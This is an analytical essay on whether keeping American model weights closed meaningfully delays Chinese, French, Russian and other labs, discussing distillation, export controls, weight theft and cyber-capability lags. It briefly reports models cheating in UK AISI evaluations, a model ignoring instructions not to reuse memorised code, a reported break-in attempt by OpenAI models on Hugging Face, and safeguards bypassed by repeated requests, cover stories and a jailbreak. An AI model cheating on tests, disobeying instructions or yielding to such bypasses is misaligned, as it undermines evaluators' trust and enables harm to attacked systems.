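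The simple case ignores further training. The chip shortage hurts Chinese labs most in pre-training, which a published model has already been through. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with 147,000 GPU-hours, 5% of the total for both models. Labs still reuse their base models in this way, as Moonshot did for K3.1 Pro and Z.ai for GLM-5.4. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, match models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times.

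AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* reports that some people in the industry think DeepSeek already supplies a nearly frontier base model and the other Chinese labs close the remaining gap through post-training. If they are right, a better American base would help those labs even more. But the account is secondhand, and it can't be true of every lab, because Kimi K3's design differs too much from DeepSeek V4-Pro's for Moonshot simply to have trained a DeepSeek model further.

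R1 was also an unusually favourable case, because reasoning training was new. An American model published today would already have had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so the easy gains would be gone. A Chinese lab with a sixteenth of the compute might add useful skills in particular fields, but it would probably struggle to improve the model much overall before its American developer released the next one.

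Compute also limited what others could do with open weights in 2024. Meta expected to own 350,000 H100s by the end of that year, while leading universities had hundreds. NTIA, a US government agency that studied open weights that year, called their effect on competition between developers uncertain. Chinese labs have more compute than universities but less than Meta, so they could do much more with American weights than a university could.

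Like ByteDance's founder, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thinks copying holds China back. He said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" if it didn't move from imitation to originality. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* compares this with the Soviet Union, where an official ordered engineers to copy an American chip exactly, which kept the industry permanently behind. If the comparison holds, American weights would help China follow more closely but perhaps make it less likely to lead. This would do little to reassure people who worry about what a close follower could do.

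### What Chinese developers did with Llama and gpt-oss

Chinese developers have had access to American weights since Meta began releasing Llama in 2023, but the best-known cases show modest gains. In November 2023 the Beijing start-up 01.AI released Yi-34B. Outside developers noticed that it had the same structure as Llama, with some parts renamed. The company changed the names back and said it had trained the weights from scratch. If so, Yi took only a design from Meta, which Meta had already described in a paper.

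DeepSeek built two of the small models that it trained on R1's answers in January 2025 from Llama's weights, one with eight billion weights and the other with 70 billion. The rest started as Qwen models, which Alibaba was giving away. By then Llama was no better a starting point than Qwen. The larger Llama model scored 70.0% on the AIME mathematics problems and 65.2% on GPQA's science questions, while a Qwen model less than half its size scored 72.6% and 62.1%.

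The closest thing to a test of what frontier American weights would add is Llama 3.1 405B, which was at the frontier when Meta published it in July 2024. Five months later, DeepSeek released its flagship, V3, which it had pre-trained itself instead of building on Llama. Llama's design needed far more arithmetic per token than V3's, so a lab short of chips had good reason to start afresh. Such a lab would have more reason to use an American model with a more efficient design.

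The military cases have drawn the most attention. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers from several Chinese institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a 13-billion-weight Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta's licence banned military use, but Meta couldn't enforce it on people who already had the weights. The company replied with a version of the futility argument, saying that one outdated model hardly mattered when China was investing so much in AI. ChatBIT is good evidence that Chinese military researchers will use whatever American weights they can download, but only weak evidence that they gained much, because the model was small and the researchers trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogue records.

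Military researchers can train their own models on the answers of American models, as well as use American weights directly. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* reviewed dozens of Chinese papers published from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that models built partly by distilling Western ones are in military and public-security use. These models may have lost the originals' safeguards. Anthropic's paper says the Chinese army already buys commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Because these Chinese models are so capable, the army has less need for Meta's older Llama models.

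OpenAI's open models provide even less evidence. The company eventually published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, kept GPT-3 closed in 2020 and returned to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025, according to the analyst firm RedMonk (2026). The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion weights, and OpenAI released it two days before the much stronger GPT-5. The flagship models of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have several times as many weights, so none of them can be gpt-oss with further training.

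American developers have not tested how much the weights of a leading reasoning model would help a Chinese lab. The record of Llama's use in China suggests that Chinese developers prefer their own weights when these are about as good as American ones, but it doesn't show what they would do with weights half a year ahead of their own.

### Chinese weights in American products

Most model weights that cross between the two countries now go from China to the United States. Meta has moved from the open Llama to the closed Muse Spark, and by early September it hadn't kept its promise to open the new model, according to RedMonk. Chinese developers are replacing Meta as a source of open models. On OpenRouter, a service that offers programmers many companies' models, Chinese models received about 48% of requests in the second week of October. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3%,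 according to The Dong-A Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper.

These OpenRouter figures exaggerate China's share of the whole market. OpenAI had 18.6% and Google 17.8%, which leaves about 4% for Anthropic, although it is one of the industry's biggest earners. Developers on OpenRouter probably look for low prices more often than other customers do. DeepSeek charges as little as 15 cents per million input tokens, while Anthropic charges $4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

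Still, American companies buy from Chinese labs. The invoicing company Ramp saw a sharp rise in American firms paying DeepSeek in June, and Microsoft was reportedly considering a DeepSeek model for its Copilot chatbot, according to Hindustan Times. Two congressional committees were investigating American technology companies for using Chinese models.

Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* offers a partial explanation. The venture capital firm argues that Chinese labs learn cheaply from American frontier models in post-training, while Western developers of open models have no lawful way to do the same. By this account, American labs' terms of service mainly restrict the American competitors who obey them. The firm acknowledges that Chinese labs also have strong researchers and base models.

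The futility argument is strongest for American models that a Chinese model has already matched. If OpenAI had published GPT-5's weights in May 2026, it would have given China little, because Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had matched GPT-5 overall in April. An American lab could wait until a Chinese lab matches each of its models and then publish that model's weights, losing almost none of its lead over China.

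The wait would be about the same in several fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity and about seven months behind in reasoning about pictures of IKEA furniture assembly. But a model can match another's overall score and still be weaker at some dangerous skill, so the lab would have to compare those skills separately.

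### Controls on weights and on access

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first American export restriction on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and officials would refuse licences by default. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) based the restriction on the risk that advanced models could help people without expertise make weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance.

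Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* sets out the exceptions. Companies based in the US and certain allied countries could export closed weights without a licence, except to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The controls also exempted all open-weight models, as well as closed models weaker than the best open one, however much compute those closed models took to train.

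An American company therefore couldn't send its weights to a partner in Beijing, but it could publish them for everyone, including that partner. *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says provisions like this made the control largely symbolic. BIS knew about the trade-off and judged that the benefits of open weights "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The control still restricted where labs could send copies of weights they never meant to publish.

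The rule's exemption for weaker closed models was based on a version of the futility argument. BIS saw no point in controlling models that were no better than those anyone could download for free. Under the exemption's wording, a strong Chinese open release could have made weaker American models exempt from the export controls.

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that it would have stifled American innovation. Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls* says the administration also thought the rule harmed diplomatic relations.

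A year later the same administration used export controls to restrict access to a model instead. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June officials ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To ensure compliance, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

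Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which GPT-5.5 could also do. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models but objected to the lack of a transparent legal process. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation and advised developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

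Z.ai announced its open-weight GLM-5.2 at 5:21 p.m. Beijing time the next day. Anthropic had received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and the match may or may not have been intended as a joke. Hindustan Times reports that Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie used the occasion to complain of AI systems "subject to revocation at any moment".

The government's power to shut off closed models makes them less attractive to foreign customers, some of whom may turn to Chinese models. The interruption was temporary, and it is unclear whether it slowed Chinese distillers.

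Washington has since been more relaxed about open weights. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for reviewing new models, which apparently excludes open-weight ones. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models to compete with Chinese ones.

### Stolen weights

A successful theft would give China the delay in the table's first row, whatever policy the labs had chosen. The delay could be negative, because a thief can take the weights before the model goes on sale. The weights would be easy to move, since a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 2.8 terabytes and would fit on a single hard drive. The four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 carried 60 hard drives.

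CNAS says American companies have invested heavily in cybersecurity and in programmes to catch insiders. Outsiders can't tell how well these defences would work against Chinese intelligence services, so any estimate of the delay from keeping weights closed assumes that labs can keep their secrets. If China had already stolen a model, publishing it would give the Chinese state nothing new, but it would give the model to everyone else.

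## What a delay of months is worth

Withholding weights delays Chinese labs in matching a new American model by roughly seven months, or perhaps 14 if American labs also stop distillation. The value of that delay depends on how much models improve in the meantime and on what anyone does with the time. The futility argument's third premise is that a delay of this size has little value.

### From months to ability

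The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so a seven-month delay is worth about eight points. OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150, in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro, which scores 158.6, seven months later. Anyone who got American models seven months late would have got GPT-5 when OpenAI's customers got GPT-5.4 Pro. A 14-month delay is worth about 16 points, roughly the gap between o3 in April 2025 (147.1) and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 (162.5).

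CAISI measured a 14-fold gap in odds between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is roughly equal to GPT-5. That gap represents about eight and a half months of American progress.

Another way to measure progress is by the length of the tasks that models can finish. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. scaling01 estimates that this horizon doubles about every four months in software engineering. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates 4.2 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, in seven months. At that rate, when the best American model can do 16-hour tasks, a model seven months behind can do tasks of a little under five hours, and one 14 months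 behind, about an hour and a half.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 7 months | Growth in 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (software, scaling01) | 3.4-fold | 11-fold |
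| 4.7 months (cybersecurity, February 2026) | 2.8-fold | 7.9-fold |
| 8 months (cybersecurity, November 2025) | 1.8-fold | 3.4-fold |

The revision between November and February changes the value of a 14-month delay more than twofold, so these factors are rough. The test also no longer measures the newest models well. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of UK AISI's longest tasks, and the institute doesn't know whether they are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and says that without this limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon. UK AISI has also found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, according to summaries on its blog.

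Epoch's index has no ceiling of this kind, but it rises unevenly. The best American score went up by almost nine points in the five months to late April 2026, then by less than one point by the end of July. A delay entirely within that later period would have put China almost no further behind on this measure. Individual scores are uncertain too. Epoch gives Kimi K3 157.3 points, with a 90% interval about five points wide, equivalent to four months of progress.

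A constant lag also becomes more valuable to the leader as models improve. If the follower's time horizon is one hour and the leader's is 3.4 hours, the gap is 2.4 hours. If both horizons double twice over the next eight months, the gap grows to 9.6 hours.

### Four months in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the best field for testing how much such a delay helps, because evaluators can date the arrival of a dangerous ability and defenders can respond to it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, got halfway on average.

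| Model | Announced or released | Average step reached | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 (6 of 10 in a later test) |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

K3 completed the attack a hundred days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Moonshot had scheduled the weights for release on 27 July, so by this measure the ability took less than four months to go from one American company to anybody with enough chips. But K3 was less reliable. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, against three of ten for Mythos Preview. That difference could be chance, since a model that succeeds 30% of the time will succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time. The average step reached is better evidence, and it puts K3 about level with Opus 4.6,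 which was five months old.

Anthropic's safeguards block advanced questions about attacks, so The Decoder reasoned that anyone distilling Claude would have collected few answers of that type, which would explain K3's weakness. If so, withholding those answers adds months to the delay in the fields the safeguards cover.

On 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). When Anthropic later tested the model, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Realtid's Swedish report *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. A difference of six in 410 is well within chance, so on this one test a Chinese lab had matched Mythos Preview in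 a little over four months. The US standards agency NIST also put GLM-5.3 about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

GLM-5.3 did worse on whole attacks than on single exploits. Irregular, an AI security company, tested it on 13 multi-stage scenarios based on real incidents, and it completed three of them at least once. In separate tests that were not identical, GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all 12. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 sometimes reproduced code from memory after being told not to. In a test of finding flaws planted in open-source software, such code contributed to about 80% of its successful runs, so tests on well-known software may overstate its ability.

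In November, the Israeli firm A Security tested models on web applications it had generated for the purpose, so no model could have seen them before. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash found 93% of the planted flaws and GLM-5.3 found 86%, as good as or better than five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The test left out Anthropic's models, and A Security ran each model inside the firm's own system of four attacking agents, which may have narrowed the differences. Still, a delay of a few months doesn't leave Chinese models weak at this work, so any protection it offers must come some other way.

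A delay of months protects people who use the time. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) calls the gap a "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners first, through Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic, the model helped Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fix more security bugs in April than in all of 2025, and almost 20 times the monthly average. Anthropic is describing its own product, and a count of bugs doesn't show how serious they were. The example is still the clearest evidence that a few months can have lasting value, because someone who downloaded GLM-5.3 in September couldn't use a flaw that Mozilla had fixed in April against anyone who had installed the update.

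If Anthropic had published the weights on 7 April, attackers and Mozilla would have started looking for vulnerabilities on the same day. Mozilla's head start required Anthropic both to keep the weights private and to restrict who could use the model.

Most organisations can't repair software at Mozilla's pace. For them, UK AISI recommends the basics: installing security updates, controlling access, configuring systems properly and logging activity. The simulated attack demonstrates a threat mainly to small, poorly protected systems. A company with the money and staff could fix its poor protection in four months, but many won't.

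Once open models have the ability, it is cheap to use and hard to control. A 100-million-token attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2 at the developers' prices. UK AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 refused openly harmful requests but complied 64% of the time when given a cover story.

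### Reasons to think the months matter little

Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told NDTV that the delay had shrunk from ten months to four and would soon be gone. He was extrapolating from two UK AISI estimates that cover only cybersecurity and have overlapping ranges. On the broader Epoch index, scaling01 found no date at which the Chinese and American trend lines would meet. scaling01 expected Chinese models to need about 11 months to reach Mythos Preview's general ability, or eight to nine if Moonshot or Z.ai kept up its faster pace. They would therefore reach it around the end of 2026 at the earliest, much later than GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

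A more careful version of the argument accepts that the delay exists but holds that the same abilities arrive anyway. The strength of this argument depends on the ability. If people can use the months to fix a weakness, as with the Firefox bugs, the benefit outlasts the delay. No comparable fix exists for a model that helps a government read its citizens' messages. A seven-month delay spares people seven months of that surveillance, which is worth something, but leaves them no better protected afterwards.

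Withholding weights also has a drawback, because users who want them will take Chinese ones. The Decoder suggested that beyond some level of ability, a "good enough" model at a low price may attract businesses more than the best model at a high one. Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one. Anthropic, which wants a long American lead, partly agrees, writing that if China adopted near-frontier models faster at home and spread cheap ones abroad, those advantages could outweigh its models' lower intelligence.

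But an American lab can compete for these users and keep its lead by publishing only models that Chinese labs have already matched. It would lose customers who want better weights than China offers, but nobody currently sells those. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he keeps wishing for cheaper and faster models but that "just being smarter is still the most important thing".

Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face relied partly on open-weight models to fight off an attempted break-in by OpenAI's models in July, The Decoder reported. This is an argument against keeping capable open models away from everyone, but a weaker one against holding back the newest model for a few months, since the defenders managed with open models that already existed.

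### Reasons to think they matter a lot

Anthropic makes the fullest case that months matter. It argues that a lead compounds because discovering better training methods takes experiments, experiments take chips, and frontier models increasingly do the research. By this argument, a lab with more chips finds more improvements, which make its models better at finding the next ones.

Suppose a lab's speed depends only on how good its own best model is. A follower seven months behind then goes through the same stages at the same speeds and stays seven months behind, but each month contains more progress as models improve. If the doubling time of task length fell from four months to two, a seven-month lag would mean an 11-fold difference in task length, as much as a 14-month lag means now. So using AI to do AI research makes a delay more valuable even if it doesn't lengthen it.

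The lag itself can grow only if the leader also has something the follower will still lack on reaching the same stage, most obviously chips. Even with an equally good model, a Chinese lab with a sixteenth of the computing power could run only a sixteenth as many AI researchers and test fewer of their ideas. If an American lab published its weights, its rivals would get the AI researcher but not the chips to run it in large numbers. They would still gain considerably, because they would skip the months needed to build their own.

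It is uncertain how far this has gone. Chinese labs benefit from AI research too, and scaling01 ranks Kimi K3 with Fable 5 at the frontier in writing the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently. Such code speeds up experiments. Clark saw early signs that K3 could do AI research, along with some brittleness. Published scores so far fit a steady lag better than a growing one, and Anthropic's argument is still a forecast.

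Countries need chips to run models as well as to improve them. According to scaling01, in an all-out race a country with a million of Nvidia's newest chips could run more copies of a model, and run them faster, than a country with only older chips. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers less than two days after launching K3. An equally capable Chinese model therefore does less for China's economy and AI research than the American original does for the United States.

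A hacking team needs far fewer chips. At GLM-5.2's price, a thousand long attempts to break into a network would cost about $46,000. America's lead in computing power therefore gives little protection against the misuse of a model that has already caught up, so for hacking, the months before it catches up matter most. Anthropic thinks armed forces could also adopt new abilities in "weeks, not years". It offers no evidence for that speed, and weapons usually take longer to change than software, but if armed forces could use a model soon after getting it, the delay would be more useful.

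Anthropic adds that a close race would push labs to release models with less testing and make governments hesitate to regulate. Chinese safety practice gives some grounds for concern. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. A longer lead over China would relieve the pressure only if American labs used it for testing, and it would not reduce competition among those labs.

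### The lag as an argument against slowing down

People who oppose slowing American AI development cite the same delay of a few months. NDTV reported that after K3's launch, David Sacks argued that the United States must not slow itself down through excessive regulation. He had earlier said that every month counts.

The futility argument is that a lead of months is hardly worth protecting by withholding weights. Anyone who accepts it, but also opposes a safety slowdown because it would lose those months, needs to explain the difference. If losing a seven-month lead by publishing weights does little harm, losing it through seven months of extra safety work should do little harm too. One possible defence is that a slowdown delays every later model, while publishing one model's weights gives away the lead only on that model. This works for a single release but not for a policy of publishing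 each new model, which would leave China days behind for good. Another defence is that being ahead matters and the size of the lead doesn't. In that case, publishing the newest weights would be a mistake, since it would bring the two countries level.

The author at 80,000 Hours accepts that the lag is short but reaches the opposite conclusion to Sacks. The author argues that Chinese labs keep up by using American chips and the answers of American models, so Washington could cut off both and gain time to make AI systems safe before building stronger ones. Anthropic agrees about why Chinese labs keep up, and wants to use the longer lead to set rules for AI and negotiate with Beijing from a stronger position.

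How much a slowdown would shrink the American lead depends, as with delayed releases, on how much Chinese labs rely on American models. If they didn't rely on them at all, a seven-month pause in American development would bring the Chinese labs nearly level. Slowing development is also harder to reverse than delaying a release. During a delay, a lab can keep working on the next model while partners use the finished one to repair their software, as Mozilla did with Mythos Preview.

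## Whether other states could do what China has done

All the evidence so far comes from China, but the futility argument's fourth premise extends it to every major power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists six companies in the top tier of Arena's ranking in March, all American or Chinese. France's Mistral AI, the strongest lab elsewhere, can buy the Nvidia chips that China can't, yet it is further behind the American labs than the leading Chinese labs are.

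### What China had to start with

Judging by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, Hindustan Times reports. That count includes people who work abroad. China also accounted for 41 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021, according to the automated summary in Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

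Outside investors explain less of China's success. According to the same summary, private AI investment in the United States was $286 billion in 2025, 23 times China's, which implies about $12 billion for China. Chinese government funds invested $184 billion, but over more than two decades. Unusually, China has a few very large technology companies that can pay for AI out of their other businesses. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than $35 billion worth of Nvidia graphics cards in October alone. However, each of the American giants has a larger number of advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined, according to Hindustan Times.

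China can also make some chips itself. Huawei's output is tiny next to Nvidia's, but no other country under American chip restrictions has comparable output. China also generates more electricity than any other country, so power has not held its labs back.

Finally, China has many labs. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that in April the ten best open-weight models were all Chinese, and the two best non-Chinese ones were American, from Google and Nvidia. The lag is usually measured by the first Chinese model to match an American one, so it may understate how far behind Chinese labs are in general. scaling01 makes a similar point about studying the two fastest-growing Chinese labs, "whose risky bets have worked out".

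For GPT-5, at least, it made little difference whether the first or the fourth Chinese lab to catch up was counted. Epoch AI's scores put Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek within about a point of GPT-5, or above it, between 7 and 24 April 2026. Counting the fourth lab instead of the first would have added 17 days to a lag of eight months. The close timing suggests that the labs benefited from the same things, such as published methods, answers from American models and rented chips, rather than one lab getting lucky.

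Having several labs mostly protects a country from falling behind when one of them does, as a country with only one serious lab would. DeepSeek has no current flagship and ByteDance has slipped, but Moonshot and Z.ai kept China's lag from growing much over the summer.

### France

Mistral was once about level with the Chinese labs. Its Large 2 model passed GPT-4's score on Epoch's index in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4 came out, compared with 14 months for the first Chinese model. Epoch estimates that Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, as much as GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3, released five months after Large 2, used less than a sixth of that compute and scored 5.5 points higher.

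The gap widened with reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1 passed OpenAI's o1-preview in four months, while Mistral took eight months to come within a point of o1-preview, with Medium 3 in May 2025.

Mistral has since built larger models. Mistral AI says it trained Large 3, released in December 2025, from scratch on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. It used 3,800 of the newer Grace Blackwell chips for Large 4, which has about a trillion weights and came out on 6 October 2026, as Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4* reports. Large 4 scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, the best of any model from outside the United States and China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*.

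| Model | Country | Index score, October 2026 | Active weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | 53 | Not published |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | China | 46 | 42 billion |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | China | 45 | 40 billion |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | China | 44 | 104 billion |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash | China | 42 | 18 billion |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | China | 39 | 16 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | France | 38 | 49–52 billion |
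| GPT-6 Luna | United States | 38 | Not published |

Large 4 is about as good as OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-6 Luna, and it uses three times as many active weights as DeepSeek V4.1-Flash to get roughly the same score. Mistral was still training the model when it released this preview, but the finished version is only slightly better. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* lists the preview at 25 and the finished model at 26 on its since-revised index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, so France's best model is further behind China's best than China's is behind America's.

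These scores give only a minimum for the lag in months. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, had already passed the level that Kimi K3 reached in July, so K3 trailed the American frontier by more than four months. If Large 4 is weaker than K3 on Epoch's index as well, it trailed by at least seven.

Mistral does better in one dangerous field, cybersecurity. Large 4 scored 82% on a test of reproducing and repairing software flaws, which Mistral calls the highest result of any model. But GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 0% and 1%, both declined some of the tasks. Xiaomi's open model scored 79%. On the other two tests in Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity index, Large 4 scored 16% and 51%.

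Export controls can't explain Mistral's position, but it has bought far fewer chips than the large Chinese companies use. In March it borrowed $830 million to install 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips near Paris, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. These are equivalent to about 35,000 H100s, while China has the equivalent of roughly 2.7 million. IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that Mistral plans to have a gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030. Mistral may also be more careful than Chinese labs about training on American models' answers, since American companies could sue it more easily. scaling01's explanation is that Europe has the money and talent but hasn't seriously tried to compete.

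### Russia

Russia is a harder test of the fourth premise, because it has few good chips and no official access to ChatGPT or Claude. Its best-known model is GigaChat, made by Sberbank, the country's largest bank. According to Xataka's *Rusia es la gran desaparecida de la carrera de la IA*, published benchmarks put GigaChat 3.1 Ultra about level with DeepSeek-V3 or Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024 and Qwen3-235B in April 2025, so Russia was about a year behind China this year. On Epoch's index, American labs had models that scored higher than both by the end of 2024.

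Sources disagree about how much of this is Russian work. Xataka describes GigaChat 3.1 Ultra as derived from DeepSeek, and the two are almost the same size, at 702 billion weights for GigaChat and 671 billion for DeepSeek. Rambler's *Как устроены российские конкуренты ChatGPT*, a Russian article from 2025, says Sberbank trained GigaChat entirely from scratch. Both could be partly right, because a lab can copy a published design and train its own weights, as China's 01.AI said it had done with Llama's design.

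Rambler also reports that the search company Yandex built YandexGPT on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, though its developers changed most of the weights. In July, Sberbank's chief executive, Herman Gref, said Yandex was still only training Qwen further. Yandex denied this, and in September released Alice AI Foundation, which it says it trained from scratch without foreign components, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» создал с нуля новую большую языковую модель* (2026).

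Alice has 80 billion weights, of which three billion are active, and Yandex trained it on 18 trillion tokens. By Epoch's formula, that took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of what DeepSeek-V3 needed. Yandex hasn't published the training cost, and outside estimates range from 150 million to 4 billion roubles, very roughly $2 million to $50 million. Even this model depends on Chinese research, since its attention method comes from Moonshot. A Russian law in force since September reserves the label "sovereign" for models with domestic code, architecture and infrastructure, but the government hasn't yet decided which models qualify.

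Sberbank replied that models under 100 billion weights are common and that only much larger ones decide a country's place in the race. It then released GigaChat 4 with open weights in late November. Business News This Week's *Sber unveils GigaChat 4*, which carries the company's announcement, ranks it among the best open-weight models in the world. Gref calls it equal to DeepSeek's. Outsiders have trouble checking this, according to HeadTopics' *ズベルバンクがAIモデル「GigaChat」最新版発表 戦争の影響下で自国AI依存を推進*, a Japanese summary of a New York Times report. The summary adds that Ukrainian attacks have damaged Russian data centres, including one that Sberbank was building, and that the war has driven engineers abroad.

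Russia can't easily get around the chip shortage as China did. Sberbank wants Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, but ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are ahead of it in line, and the version on sale is better suited to running models than training them. The Russian chip designer Baikal promises AI chips for 2029 or 2030, Xataka reports.

### India, South Korea, Japan and the Gulf

Several other governments are paying for models of their own. South Korea chose five consortia in 2025 to build national models, India backs the start-up Sarvam AI, Japan subsidises training runs, and the United Arab Emirates funded the Falcon series. If Large 4 is the best model from outside the United States and China, as Artificial Analysis ranks it, none of these models that the firm had tested scored above 38. Their lag was therefore also at least seven months, but the ranking doesn't set an upper limit on it.

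Some of these projects started from Chinese weights. The first version of K2 Think, an Emirati reasoning model from 2025, was a Qwen model with further training.

### What a directed programme could do

Most of the evidence so far comes from companies, which depend on investors and customers for money. A government that considered AI vital could spend much more and could easily pay for a lab the size of DeepSeek.

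Other states could also obtain the hardware for a training run on DeepSeek's scale. A Grace Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic per second as an H100. If Mistral used its 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips as efficiently as DeepSeek used its H800s, it could repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek V4-Pro in about five weeks. A run the size of xAI's Grok-3, which Epoch AI puts at 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take about three and a half years on the same chips, or almost a year on the 13,800 newer ones. Few labs have matched DeepSeek's efficiency, so the real times would be longer. A government would also need several times as much computing power for experiments as for the run itself.

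A state could also do things that a company like Mistral would avoid, such as telling its intelligence services to steal weights or collect answers from American models through false accounts. Collecting answers this way has become harder since American labs tightened their safeguards this autumn.

Skilled people are harder to get quickly. But Mistral matched GPT-4 with a small team about 15 months after its founding in 2023, so a rich country with a few hundred good researchers could probably build its own model within two years, perhaps a year behind the frontier. Catching up has since become more complicated, especially in reinforcement learning. To keep its lag as short as China's, a country would probably need several such labs, or the same American help that Chinese labs had.

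China's progress is weak evidence that state-directed programmes work. The state has spent heavily on AI, but DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and Moonshot is a private start-up. A government project might do worse than these companies, or better if it had more chips. No state other than the United States and China has yet tried on a large enough scale to show which.

### Who would gain most from American weights

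If each state could otherwise use only its own models, published American weights would help the weakest states most. They would save Russia more than a year, France at least seven months, and a country without a serious lab the time needed to build one. China, which is closest behind the US, would gain least. By this measure, the futility argument is weaker for the other states than for China.

States can already download Chinese models, which are only four to six months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI. A government with a few dozen suitable chips can run one, regardless of what its own labs have achieved. Even Mistral offers customers Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Obtaining the weights of American models would therefore save most states only those few months.

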